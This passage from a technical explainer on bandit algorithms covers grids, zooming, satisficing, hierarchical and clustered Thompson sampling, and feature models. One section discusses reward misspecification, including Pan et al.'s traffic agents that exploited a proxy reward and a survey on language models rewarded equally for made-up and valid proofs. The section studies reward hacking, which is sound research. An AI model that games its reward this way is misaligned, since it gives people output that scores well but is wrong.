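Many options have more than one setting, such as a dose and the time between doses. A grid with spacing ε in d dimensions needs (1/ε)^d options, and the best achievable rate becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)). The next table applies this to a million rounds, again with L = 1 and without constants. The regret column also leaves out logarithms.

| Dimensions | Regret rate | Regret | Grid steps per dimension | Options |
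|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 16 | 270 |
| 5 | T^(6/7) | 139,000 | 5 | 3,000 |
| 10 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 | 2.5 | 11,000 |

When each option has ten settings, a million rounds are enough to try only two or three levels of each setting. How finely the agent can divide the options depends on their covering dimension, which describes how fast the number of pieces grows as the pieces get smaller. If all ten settings move together in practice, the options lie along a line, and the agent can treat the ten settings as one.

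The even grid also works with some biased feedback. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025) study a platform that pays customers to try products other than their current favorite, and the payment makes customers rate the product too highly. They assume the bias is zero without a payment and grows at most in proportion to the payment. An even grid then keeps the rate T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for both regret and total payments.

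### Zooming in on the promising part of the range

An even grid places as many options in the worst part of the range as in the best. The zooming algorithm, which Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal introduced in 2008, adds options only where the results justify them. The agent keeps a set of active options and repeats the following steps.

1. For each active option, it computes the average reward so far and a confidence radius r = √(2 ln T / (n + 1)), where n is the number of times it has played that option. The true mean is very likely to lie within r of the average.
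2. It treats an active option as covering every point whose mean reward could differ from its own by at most r. On the line, these are the points within r/L. The agent doesn't yet know the option's value precisely enough to distinguish it from such close neighbors.
3. If some point is not covered by any active option, the agent makes that point active.
4. It plays the active option with the highest value of average + 2r. One r allows for error in the option's own average, and the other allows for a better point nearby.

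With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, an agent that starts with the option at 0.5 gives it a radius of about 4.3, which covers the whole line. After 73 plays the radius drops below 0.5, so the option no longer covers the ends of the line, and the agent activates a new option there. Options that do well get more plays, so their radii shrink and new options appear close to them, while options that do badly get few plays and keep large radii, so each remains the only active option in its area.

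Slivkins proves that an option whose mean is Δ below the best is played at most about 18 ln T / Δ² times, and that two active options that are both at least Δ below the best are more than Δ/3 apart in the distance measure. This spacing limits how many options can be active in a bad region.

### Splitting regions in a tree

Hierarchical Optimistic Optimization (HOO), by Bubeck and colleagues, divides the range more and more finely using a binary tree. The root stands for the whole range, and each region splits into two halves.

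1. Each region in the tree has an optimistic value. This is the average reward from all plays inside the region, plus an allowance for having few plays, plus an allowance for how much values can vary within the region. If the optimistic values of both halves are lower, the region takes the higher of the two instead.
2. The agent starts at the root and moves to whichever half has the higher optimistic value, until it reaches a region it has never tried.
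3. It plays a point there, adds the region to the tree, and updates every region on the path back to the root.

The tree therefore grows deepest where rewards are high. A region's average reward pools the options within it, and the mix changes as the agent comes to favor the better half, as it did with the wine drinker's categories. This does no harm here, because if values within a region differ by at most w, the average can't fall more than w below the region's best point, whatever the mix, apart from sampling noise. Adding w to the average therefore gives a safe upper limit on the value of that point. This only works if the designer knows w, and categories with no known distance between their members need other methods.

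### When adaptive refinement beats an even grid

In the worst case, zooming has the same regret rate as an even grid. If nearly every option is close to the best, as in the example with the small bump, zooming has no bad region to skip. The saving depends on how many options are nearly as good as the best. Slivkins measures this with the zooming dimension, which is like the covering dimension but counts, at each scale r, only the pieces needed to cover options that are between r and 2r below the best. The regret rate is T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is now the zooming dimension.

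Suppose the mean reward falls linearly with distance from a single best point. The options whose mean reward is within 2r of the best then form a ball with a radius proportional to r, and the same number of pieces of size r/3 covers it whatever r is. The zooming dimension is therefore zero, and regret is of order √T however many settings each option has. For two settings and a million rounds, that is about 1,000, compared with the even grid's guarantee of about 32,000.

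The comparison overstates zooming's advantage, because it uses the grid's worst-case guarantee and a single peak is an easy problem for a grid too. On a line, an option k steps from the peak is about k/K worse than the best, so the agent needs only about (K/k)² ln T plays to rule it out, which adds about (K/k) ln T to its regret. Summed over all the options, this is roughly K ln K ln T. The agent can therefore use about √(T / ln T) options, and its regret is also close to √T. With more dimensions, zooming does have an advantage, because most of a grid's options lie far from the peak and the agent has to rule them all out.

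In practice, the constants can matter more than the rates. Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere (2014), in *Lipschitz Bandits*, compared the methods on a line over 25,000 rounds, with one triangular and one quadratic reward function. They gave the even grid about 50 options and placed the best point between grid points to avoid favoring the grid. Their method, which ran on this grid and used results from neighboring options to tighten its estimates, had the lowest regret on both functions. KL-UCB, a standard bandit method that does not use similarity between options, also beat some of the adaptive methods.

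Most of the regret of zooming and HOO came from loose confidence bounds rather than from poor placement of options. Under the radius formula above, with L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, an option needs about 1,840 plays before its radius falls to 0.1, which leaves the agent little time to refine anything. Magureanu and colleagues also tried versions of zooming and HOO with tighter bounds. These did better than the originals but worse than the best grid method, and nobody had proved guarantees for them. For the quadratic function, the theoretical choice is a much coarser grid of about (T / ln T)^(1/4) options, or seven in this case, because small gaps between options add little regret when the peak is rounded. Switching to that grid lowered the regret further.

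These results suggest trying an even grid first when there are only one or two dimensions and the run is short. Zooming is more attractive when there are several dimensions, the run is long, and there is good reason to expect only a small region to be close to the best.

Both approaches require knowing L. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) shows that when L is unknown, the best possible regret rises from T^(2/3) L^(1/3) to T^(2/3) L^(1/2), which is double for L = 64.

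### Choosing representatives without a grid

Some sets of options can't easily be arranged on a line or grid, but an agent that faces many related tasks can find good representatives from experience. In *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families*, Zhou, Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) draw a task at random, find its best option, add that option to a list, and repeat. On a new task, the agent chooses only from the list. The regret has the same two parts as before. The part from learning depends on the length of the list instead of the full number of options, and the part from the gap is the average loss per round from not having the other options.

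Picking the options with the highest average rewards would not work as well. In an example from the paper, options 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of 1, 0.9 and −0.1 in one kind of task, and 0, 0.1 and 1 in another equally common kind. Options 1 and 2 have the highest averages, at 0.5 each, but both do well only in the first kind. An agent that has both and always uses the better one averages 0.55. With options 1 and 3 it would average 1, even though option 3 alone averages only 0.45.

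Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tasks with 500 options and 500 rounds, using lists of 10. It had lower regret than zooming, but it had used 3,000 earlier trials on ten related tasks, which zooming had not. Zooming was also at a disadvantage because its confidence radii allow for noise, while the agent saw each option's true mean reward as soon as it tried the option. A more informative comparison is with a version of Thompson sampling that based its starting beliefs on the true rewards of all 500 options in the ten earlier tasks. That agent still chose among all 500 options, and it did worse than the one limited to 10. The shorter list itself therefore seems to have helped, at least over so few rounds.

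### Settling for good enough

So far, the agent has aimed for the best option and accepted gaps as a drawback. A designer can instead choose an easier target from the start. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, call an option satisficing if it is close to the best but takes much less information to find.

Suppose there are K options whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one try reveals an option's reward exactly. After t tries, the chance of having found the best option is at most t/K, which is tiny if K is a million. But an agent that stops at the first option worth at least 0.95 needs only 20 tries on average, however many options there are. Thompson sampling does badly here because it will probably try a new option in almost every round, losing about 0.5 each time. It keeps trying new options because some untried option is nearly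 always better than everything seen so far.

How high the agent should set its standard depends on how much future rounds count. Russo and Van Roy give each round a weight α times that of the round before, so with α = 0.99 the whole future counts as much as 100 rounds at full weight. If the agent accepts anything within ε of 1, it searches for about 1/ε rounds and loses about 1/(2ε) in the process. After that it loses ε/2 per round on average, or ε/(2(1 − α)) in total. The sum of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at ε = √(1 − α), where it is 1/√(1 − α). With α = 0.99, the agent should accept anything above 0.9, for a total loss of at most about 10, while Thompson sampling loses 50 when the number of options is unlimited. With α = 0.9999, the agent's loss is at most about 100 and Thompson sampling's is 5,000.

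This is the same kind of trade-off as the grid's, but it depends on the agent knowing what counts as a good reward rather than on similar options having similar values. If no option were worth more than 0.8, an agent that searched until it found one worth 0.9 would never stop.

Russo and Van Roy also measure performance by satisficing regret, which compares the agent's reward with a target D below the best. Over the whole discounted future, ordinary regret is larger by exactly D/(1 − α), so readers can see how much reward the tolerance D allows the agent to give up.

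### Comparing the agent with a blurred option

Satisficing lowers the target by a fixed amount. Smoothed regret, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced, instead compares the agent's performance with that of the best smoothed option. Smoothing an option a means replacing it with a point picked at random between a − h and a + h, so its value becomes an average over that interval. The designer chooses h, which is called the bandwidth.

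The main example uses losses. The expected loss at a is 0.25 + 1.5 |a − 0.5|, which is lowest at 0.5. The one exception is a secret point, where the expected loss is only 0.1. No agent can expect to find a single point on a continuous line, so ordinary regret grows by at least 0.15 in nearly every round, however well the agent has learned the rest of the curve. Smoothing removes the secret point, because a random draw from an interval has no chance of hitting it. The best smoothed option is the one centered on 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.75h.

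The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the losses, such as a Lipschitz condition. Smoothed regret is of order √(T/h). Over a million rounds, that is about 3,200 for h = 0.1 and 10,000 for h = 0.01. The narrower bandwidth sets a harder target, with a loss of 0.2575 instead of 0.325 in the example, and the agent takes longer to reach it. A single method can cover every bandwidth, but its regret is then of order (√T)/h, which is ten times as high at h = 0.01.

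If the losses satisfy a Lipschitz condition, smoothing adds at most Lh to the regret per round. Balancing TLh against √(T/h) gives regret of order T^(2/3) L^(1/3), the same as for the even grid. Smoothing helps when the condition fails. A few sharp jumps can force L to be very large, which makes the ordinary guarantee useless even if the rest of the curve is smooth.

### When the reward itself is wrong

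In all the calculations so far, finer options become more favorable as the number of rounds grows, because more data reduces random noise. These calculations assume that reward equals real value. If the reward for some options differs from their real value, more data only makes the agent more certain of wrong estimates of their value.

When the errors have a known limit, finer options never weaken the guarantee, but they soon stop improving it much. Suppose the reward for each option is off by at most b. An agent that learns these rewards perfectly and picks the highest can lose up to 2b in real value, on top of the gap of L/K. With b = 0.05 and L = 1, it can lose at most 0.15 per round with 20 options, 0.124 with 42, and 0.1 with an unlimited number.

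The stronger case for coarse options is that they reduce the overestimate that comes from selecting the top scorer. Suppose 100 items are equally good, and the reward for each contains an independent error from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The highest error averages about 2.5s, so the top scorer looks that much better than it is. If the designer puts the items into four groups of 25, the average error in each group has a standard deviation of only s/5, and the top group looks only about 0.2s better than it is.

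All the items in this example are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks, and the example shows only how misleading the winning score can be. Suppose instead that the items' real values also vary, with the same standard deviation s as the errors, and that items are grouped at random. The top item now scores about 3.5s above average, of which about 1.8s is real value and the rest is error. The top group scores about 0.3s above average, and again half of that is real. Grouping has removed most of the error but also most of the real advantage, so the agent would do much better choosing single items. Independent errors are therefore not enough to justify coarse options. The members of each group also need to be similar in real value, so that averaging removes errors without hiding real differences.

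Averaging doesn't reduce errors that a whole group shares. If a reward overrates long answers, it overrates a category of long answers by just as much as it overrates the answers themselves. With the same four groups, the top group is overrated by about 0.7s if half of the error variance is shared within each group, and by about 1.03s if all of it is.

Grouping is most useful when scoring errors are rare and large. Suppose 99 items score 0.5 and are worth 0.5, while one scores 1 because of a loophole and is worth nothing. An agent that chooses single items picks that one every time and gets no real value. An agent that chooses among four equal groups picks the group containing it, which averages 0.52 in reward and 0.48 in real value. But if the score of 1 is genuine, choosing single items gets 1 and choosing groups gets only 0.52. Grouping is therefore better here only if the chance that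 the top score is false exceeds one half. A designer who could estimate that chance could instead mark down suspicious scores and keep the finer options.

### An experiment with finer actions

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of whether finer actions make a flawed reward more harmful. They trained agents on a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants, and then measured a separate true reward. One of their environments simulates highway traffic. The agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars, and sees the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving.

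One traffic task shows how the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. Cars have to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favors short commutes, while the proxy favors a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which let the more numerous highway cars keep moving fast. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

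To test the effect of finer actions, Pan and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed and rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. A smaller ε allowed more distinct accelerations. As the actions became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

With finer control, the agent moved to behavior that earned about the same proxy reward but was worse in reality. If finer control had simply made the agent better at maximizing the proxy, the proxy reward should have risen. As in the guessing example, the reward may have given similar scores to very different results.

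This is limited evidence for choosing coarse options. It comes from one environment and one network size, and Pan and colleagues included it mainly to check that their findings about larger networks held for other kinds of capability. Rounding also differs from grouping, since each rounded acceleration is still one specific action, not a mixture. Greater capability wasn't always harmful in their experiments. They found a drop in true reward for five of the nine flawed proxy rewards they tested across four environments. In a flying game where the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points under the true reward.

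*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, describes a similar mechanism in language models. It argues that any practical reward compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so a valid proof and a made-up argument can receive the same score. Stronger optimization then pushes a model toward whichever is easier to produce. On this account, coarse options could limit how far the model searches, but the proof and the made-up argument would still receive the same score. The survey therefore treats making the reward more informative and restraining the optimization as separate remedies.

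## Learning about categories and their members together

A designer can combine coarse and fine options. The agent can keep one estimate for each category and another for each item in it, using the category estimates to choose a category and the item estimates to choose an item within it. Pandey, Chakrabarti and Agarwal proposed this two-level design in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Dependent Arms* (2007). The wine drinker who judges by region picks a bottle at random within the region she chooses, while a two-level agent also learns which bottle to order.

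### Two-level Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) applies Thompson sampling to both categories and items. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the agent keeps a separate Beta belief for each category and each item. In each round, the agent takes these steps:

1. It draws a random value from the belief of each category.
2. It chooses the category with the highest draw.
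3. It draws a random value for each item in that category and ignores all other items.
4. It plays the item with the highest draw and receives the reward.
5. It updates the beliefs for both the item and its category.

With 1,000 items in 20 categories of 50, the agent makes 70 draws per round instead of 1,000. It can also neglect a poor category without testing every item in it.

The agent's belief about a category is still a pooled estimate, but the mix of items behind it changes as the agent learns. Suppose a larger version of the earlier category A has one item that succeeds 90% of the time and nine that succeed 10% of the time. Random picks from A succeed 18% of the time. As the agent learns which item is good, it picks that item more often, and the success rate rises toward 90%. A's overall average rises more slowly because it includes the early failures. By the standard estimate of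 how often Thompson sampling tries poor items, the average would be about 71% after 100 plays of A and 87% after 1,000.

The usual guarantee for Thompson sampling assumes that each option has a fixed mean reward, so it doesn't apply to a category that drifts like this. Carlsson and colleagues instead compare the real categories with fixed substitutes. They replace the best category, meaning the one that contains the best item, with an option that has the mean reward of that category's worst item, and they replace a rival category with an option that has the mean reward of the rival's best item. The real categories are at least as easy to tell apart as these substitutes, so the agent plays the rival at most about ln T / D times in T rounds. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the substitutes' success rates, a measure of how easily data can distinguish them. Over 10,000 rounds,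 the bound is about 50 plays if the substitutes succeed 30% and 60% of the time, and about 450 if they succeed 50% and 60% of the time.

### When grouping helps

The comparison works only if the worst item in the best category is better than the best item in every other category. This condition is called strong dominance. Two numbers describe how comfortably a set of categories meets it:

- The width of the best category, w\*, is the difference between its best and worst items.
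- The separation of another category, d, is the difference between the worst item in the best category and the best item in the other one. Strong dominance means that every separation is above zero.

Let A\* be the number of items in the best category, K the number of other categories, and γ the average of w\*/d over those other categories. Carlsson and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

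√((A\* + K(1 + γ)) · T ln T)

Without grouping, the total number of items N replaces A\* + K(1 + γ), so this sum acts as an effective number of options. The table applies it to the 1,000 items in 20 categories of 50, assuming all separations are equal and ignoring constants.

| Width of best category | Separation | Effective number of options | Guarantee relative to no grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
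| 0 | any | 69 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 88 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 639 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,019 | 1.01 |

Grouping helps most when the best category is small, its items are similar, and the other categories are clearly worse. It gains nothing when the best category is wide and its worst items are barely better than the best items in other categories. It also gains little when most items are in the best category, because the agent still has to compare them one by one. The widths of the other categories don't appear in the formula.

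Carlsson and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 3,000 rounds. They also tried items whose values followed a wavy curve, so strong dominance failed but neighboring items still had similar values. With 1,000 items in 32 categories, two-level Thompson sampling had much lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling and three other methods.

More levels of categories can make learning worse. In another test, with 500 items, regret was still rising at a constant rate after 20,000 rounds when the agent worked down a full tree of nested categories, but regret grew more and more slowly when the agent used a single layer of 20 categories. Items that shared a branch high in the tree had very different values, so the agent ruled out whole branches too early.

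Recent theory still relies on strong dominance. *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-level method to normally distributed rewards under the same assumption. Its regret bound is lower when the items in each category have a natural order and their values rise to a single peak.

### A good item in a poor category

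Suppose the agent chooses between category A, which has one item worth 0.9 and nine worth 0.1, and category B, which has ten items worth 0.5 each. A contains the best item, but its other items are worse than everything in B, so A does not strongly dominate B.

B's average soon settles near 0.5. If the first five plays of A go to five different items, there is about a one-in-three chance that all five fail. The agent's belief about A is then Beta(1, 6), which gives a draw above 0.5 with probability 1/64. The agent therefore returns to A about once in 64 rounds, and each further failure halves that rate. If the first seven items fail and the eighth is the good one, the sixth, seventh and eighth plays of A take about 64 + 128 + 256 = 448 rounds in total. During that time the agent plays B and loses 0.4 per round.

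The delay continues after the agent finds the good item. After one success, the agent's belief about the item is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, but the agent uses this belief only in rounds when it has chosen A. Its belief about A is Beta(2, 8), so it returns to A only about once in 51 rounds, and it needs several more successes before A looks competitive. This is a temporary form of the self-confirming rankings that pooled estimates can produce, since a low estimate prevents the plays that would correct it.

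The outcome depends heavily on luck. An agent that finds the good item on its first or second play of A may do very well, but this is rare in a category with 100 items and only one good one. Twenty plays of items worth 0.1 produce about two successes, after which the agent returns to A roughly once in 9,000 rounds.

Ordinary Thompson sampling over all 20 items avoids this problem. The leading term of its regret bound is about 110 over 10,000 rounds, while the 448 rounds of waiting alone add about 180 to the two-level agent's regret.

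*Clus-UCB* (Gore and Chaporkar, 2025) reports a similar case, run for a million rounds. One category had items worth 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69, and the other had items worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A two-level agent that judged categories by their average did badly because it could not quickly tell that the second category contained the best item. Always playing the 0.69 item would lose only 0.01 per round, which is less than the loss in the example with A and B.

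### Comparing remedies

The simplest change is to judge each category by the best average among its items. After seven failures and one success, A's overall average is 0.125, but its best item has a perfect record, so the agent would return to A much sooner. But this doesn't help the agent find the good item in the first place, and it can make the agent overrate a category, because the highest of many noisy averages is usually too high. In the tests on the wavy curve, a method of this kind did worse than the ordinary two-level version.

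If the agent picks at random within groups, splitting A produces a group that beats B only when the good item is in a group by itself. With two random groups of five, the group containing the good item averages 0.26. Pairing the good item with just one poor item gives an average of 0.5, the same as B. A designer who doesn't know which item is good therefore has to split A completely, and the agent then needs separate evidence about each item.

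A third approach keeps the categories but allows for differences within them. Gore and Chaporkar's method, Clus-UCB, requires the designer to state a maximum width β for each category, which is the most that the values of its items can differ. If an item is worth q, then no other item in its category can be worth less than q − β. After playing every item once, the agent calculates an upper limit for each item's value, which is the highest q that fits both the item's own results and those of the other items in its category. The agent then plays the item with the highest limit.

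In A, the width is 0.8, so one item could be worth 0.9 even if the other nine give results near 0.1. In B, the width is close to zero, so a result from any item is evidence about all ten, and ruling out B adds little more regret than ruling out a single item. Counting only the leading terms, this lowers the regret over 10,000 rounds from about 110 to about 45.

Understating the best category's width can undo the benefit. If the designer gives A a width of 0.3, evidence from the nine poor items lowers the good item's limit toward 0.4, and the agent favors B. Gore and Chaporkar found that this error can lead to large regret, possibly growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Overstating a width is safe, and so is understating the width of any other category. The designer doesn't know which category is best, so the cautious choice is to overestimate all the widths. The agent can't keep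 the full benefit if it has to learn the widths itself, because any ordinary bandit problem fits into categories when their widths can be arbitrary.

In simulations, Clus-UCB consistently had lower regret than KL-UCB, which ignores the categories. The simpler two-level policy sometimes did even better, although it has no comparable long-run guarantee.

### Sharing information through a prior

Under a hierarchical prior, the items in a category are related but different. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea for related tasks, such as making recommendations to different users, but the same formulas work for items in a category. The category has an unknown mean μ. Each item's value is drawn from a normal distribution around μ with standard deviation σ₀, and each reward is the item's value plus noise with standard deviation σ.

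To apply Thompson sampling, the agent first draws a plausible μ for each category. It then draws a value for every item, given that μ and the item's own rewards, and plays the item with the highest value. For an item with n plays and total reward S, the draw is centered on

(μ/σ₀² + S/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

The category mean carries as much weight as σ²/σ₀² plays of the item, or 25 plays when σ = 0.5 and σ₀ = 0.1. The category's influence fades as the item is played more.

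Unlike in two-level Thompson sampling, the agent compares all the items directly, so it can choose a promising item without first choosing its category. It also estimates μ differently, counting each item as one observation with variance σ₀² + σ²/n, so even an item with thousands of plays can't dominate the estimate. In a pooled average, an item with 99% of the plays would get 99% of the weight.

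The assumed spread σ₀ is now critical. Suppose the agent knows the nine poor items in A well and has never tried the tenth. If σ₀ matches the actual spread of A's items, 0.24, the tenth item's draw has about a 6% chance of exceeding 0.5 in each round. If σ₀ is 0.1, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Hong and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent knows the spread, and they estimate it from past data in their experiments.

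*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) applies hierarchical priors directly to options. Its method, mixed-effect Thompson sampling, lets each option depend on several shared effects, such as the categories it belongs to. Regret grows with the square root of an effective number of options, which can be far smaller than the actual number when a few effects explain most of the differences between options. The method also uses less memory because it doesn't track how each option's estimate relates to every other's. With 20 shared effects and 10,000 options, memory use is proportional to about 10,400 instead of 100 million.

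These guarantees concern Bayes regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. A lopsided category like A is very unlikely under a narrow prior, so it barely affects that average, even if the agent does badly on it.

A prior can also come from knowledge outside the data. In *NCCL-BOT*, Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses how graphics processors exchange data. They based its starting estimates on an existing model's predictions of how long each method would take. When they replayed recorded measurements, agents without these estimates lost more on average in every scenario. An agent that already knows roughly which items in A are promising could likewise try those first.

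### Weaker assumptions about the order of categories

Strong dominance may be too much to expect of a real catalog. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2020), in *Categorized Bandits*, compare it with a stricter and a looser way of ordering categories:

- Under group-sparse dominance, a known threshold separates the best category from the rest. No item in the best category falls below it, and no item elsewhere rises above it.
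- Under strong dominance, such a threshold exists but the agent doesn't know where it is.
- Under first-order dominance, the categories may overlap. If they are the same size, the best category's top item is at least as good as any other category's top item, its second item is at least as good as the other's second, and so on.

Under all three, the dominant category contains the best item. None of them applies to A and B, because A has the better top item but B has the better second item.

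Jedor and colleagues checked these orderings against a month of click rates from four product categories on the French shopping site Cdiscount. One large category strongly dominated the small one, because its worst product had a click rate of 0.8%, compared with 0.69% for the small category's best. Two other categories overlapped but met the first-order condition. No category dominated all the others. The category with the best product did not dominate one of its rivals, and that product was so far ahead of the next one in its category that the researchers suspected it was an outlier. If the product's click rate had been 5% lower, the rival category would have dominated under the first-order condition, so a single unusually good item can break the assumption in practice too.

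Knowing how categories are ordered reduces regret less when the ordering is looser. With strong dominance, a method with the lowest possible long-run regret needs to test only one item from each inferior category, and testing the worst item adds the least regret. If that item is clearly below the best item found elsewhere, its category can't be the best one. First-order dominance doesn't allow this inference. Suppose one category has items worth 1 and 0.6, and the other has items worth 0.8 and 0.4. Knowing the ordering then lowers the minimum long-run regret by only about 4%, according to the formula Jedor and colleagues derive for this case.

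Even strong dominance doesn't improve the worst case if it allows ties. If all items have the same value except one that is slightly better, that item's category dominates, but knowing the categories doesn't help find it. Regret can then still grow like √(NT), where N is the total number of items, as it does without categories. This is consistent with the bound for two-level Thompson sampling, because γ in that bound grows without limit as the separation approaches zero.

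One of their methods, CATSE, drops a category once the data show that another dominates it. With its test for strong dominance, the agent would wrongly drop A, because the nine poor items in A would fall clearly below B before the agent had enough evidence about the good one. Their other method, Murphy sampling, is Thompson sampling in which the agent discards any set of draws that violates the assumed ordering and draws again.

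In simulations with 50 items in five overlapping categories, both methods had lower regret over 10,000 rounds than methods that ignored the ordering. UCT, a standard tree-search method, did poorly. The best item was worth 5 and the next best in its category was worth 4, while each of the other categories had an item worth 4.5. Jedor and colleagues explain that if early results make the best item look bad, the agent moves to another category and returns only about ln T times in T rounds. On those returns, it tries the best item only about ln(ln T) times. After a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and ln(ln T) is less than 3.

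### Categories whose rewards change

Another approach is to assume nothing about how a category's rewards change over time. *Hierarchical Adversarial Bandits for Online Configuration Optimization* (Shabat, Avin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ABoB. One bandit method chooses the category, and a separate one in each category chooses the item. Both levels use methods designed for adversarial problems, in which rewards can change from round to round in any pattern. ABoB suits computer systems whose best settings depend on the current workload.

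Shabat and colleagues give a worst-case bound of the same order as for a bandit method without categories, however the designer groups the items. But their argument has a gap, because it compares the agent with a category whose internal method has been learning in every round. A category that the agent seldom chooses has had much less practice, so its rewards are lower. The usual adversarial guarantee covers rewards that change, but not the better rewards a category would have produced with more practice. A's hidden item is such a case, so the bound doesn't show how ABoB would handle it.

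ABoB performed well in tests where similar options perform similarly. In one simulation, 256 options lay on a grid and the best point moved over time. With 16 categories of neighboring options, ABoB's regret averaged 435, 91% lower than the 4,879 for the same bandit method without categories. On a live storage system with 256 configurations and six alternating workloads, using categories reduced regret from 7,819 to 4,025, or about 49%. When Shabat and colleagues replayed the recorded rewards several times, the reduction was 27%. The replay is probably the better guide to the typical gain because it averages over repeated runs.

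### Contest sizes at Dream11

*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment on Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform where users pay to enter contests with virtual teams of real athletes. The agent changes how many entries each contest allows. The designers sorted the contests it could change into four buckets, and the agent picks a high, medium or low size for each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 options. All the contests in a bucket get the same setting, so the agent can't learn that one of them should be larger and another smaller.

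The hierarchy in this system covers situations rather than options. A tree starts with the whole platform and divides into tournaments, matches and groups of similar users. At each node, the agent estimates each option's uplift, its improvement over leaving all four buckets at medium. The reward is a weighted sum of the uplifts in revenue, engagement and a proxy for long-term retention, with revenue given twice the weight of each of the others.

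The agent first combines estimates from the smaller groups into estimates for the larger ones. It then works back down the tree. Each node keeps its own estimate for an option if that estimate is statistically significant, and otherwise inherits its parent's. Finally, the agent chooses an option for each user group, with a bonus for options whose effects are still uncertain.

Inheritance gives new or small groups a reasonable starting point, but the cutoff is abrupt. Suppose an option raises the reward by 2% in a small group, but there is still too little data to rule out zero effect. If the parent's estimate is −1%, the agent uses −1%. It may then try the option less often in that group and so take longer to detect the benefit. A hierarchical prior would give the group's own result some weight from the start. The cutoff can also let false positives through. With 80 alternatives to the baseline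 and a 5% error rate, about four would pass at each node even if none made a difference.

In a randomized test on 6 million users in February and March 2025, revenue (the entry fees users paid) was 0.42% higher than with the existing catalog (p = 0.041). After the rollout to all users in May, Agrawal and colleagues measured an increase of 0.51% (p = 0.034). The number of daily active users did not change significantly in either period. Both p-values are only a little below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence for a gain is moderate.

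These comparisons tested the whole system against the previous catalog, so they can't show how much inheritance contributed. Agrawal and colleagues tested inheritance separately only in offline simulations, where it reduced regret by 4% with data from the first test and 5% with data from the rollout. The system was already using inheritance when it collected those data, so they may contain little evidence about options it avoided because of their inherited estimates.

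## Describing options by features

A category label records only one fact about an option. A designer who knows more can describe each option by a list of numbers called features, such as a wine's price, age and sweetness, and let the agent learn how reward depends on them. The agent can then predict the reward of a wine it has never tried. The simplest way to do this is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

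predicted reward = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the option's features and θ₁ to θ_d are the weights the agent learns. The agent needs only d weights, however many options there are. Categories are a special case in which each category has a feature that is 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, and the weights are the pooled estimates.

### Features group options too

If two items have identical features, the model predicts the same reward for both, whatever the weights. Suppose one is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4. A prediction of 0.6 is wrong by 0.2 for each, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. Agents usually fit the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The shared prediction then pools the data from both items, and comes to 0.76 if the better item supplies 90% of the data. More data won't separate the items, and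 neither will a neural network, because its inputs are the same for both.

A linear model can also be wrong about items with different features. Suppose dry, medium and sweet wines are worth 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The best straight-line fit to these values is flat at 0.6, and the error is again 0.2. This time the designer can fix the problem without new information, by adding the square of sweetness as another feature.

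### Context that cannot change the ranking

In a contextual bandit, features can describe the situation as well as the options. A natural first attempt adds the two parts together:

predicted reward = (a term for the reader) + (a term for the article)

When the agent compares two articles for the same reader, the reader's term is the same for both and cancels out. The model therefore ranks the articles in the same order for every reader, no matter how much information about the readers it uses.

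Suppose sports fans click on a sports article at a rate of 0.8 and a political article at 0.4, while people who follow politics click at rates of 0.2 and 0.6. With equal amounts of data on each combination of reader and article, the model predicts a click rate of 0.6 for sports fans and 0.4 for politics followers, whichever article they see. It has learned which readers click more, but this doesn't help it choose an article.

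The model needs an interaction term, a feature that depends on the reader and the article together. Here, a feature that is 1 when the article matches the reader's interest and 0 otherwise is enough. If the model gives this feature a weight of 0.4 and adds 0.4 for sports fans and 0.2 for the other readers, it predicts all four values exactly.

Alternatively, each option can have its own weights on the reader's features. Aouali notes that the designer then doesn't have to construct combined features by hand, but the agent has to learn about each option separately. With 20 reader features and a million articles, the agent must learn 20 million weights, although hierarchical priors can reduce the amount of data it needs.

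### The cost of a misspecified model

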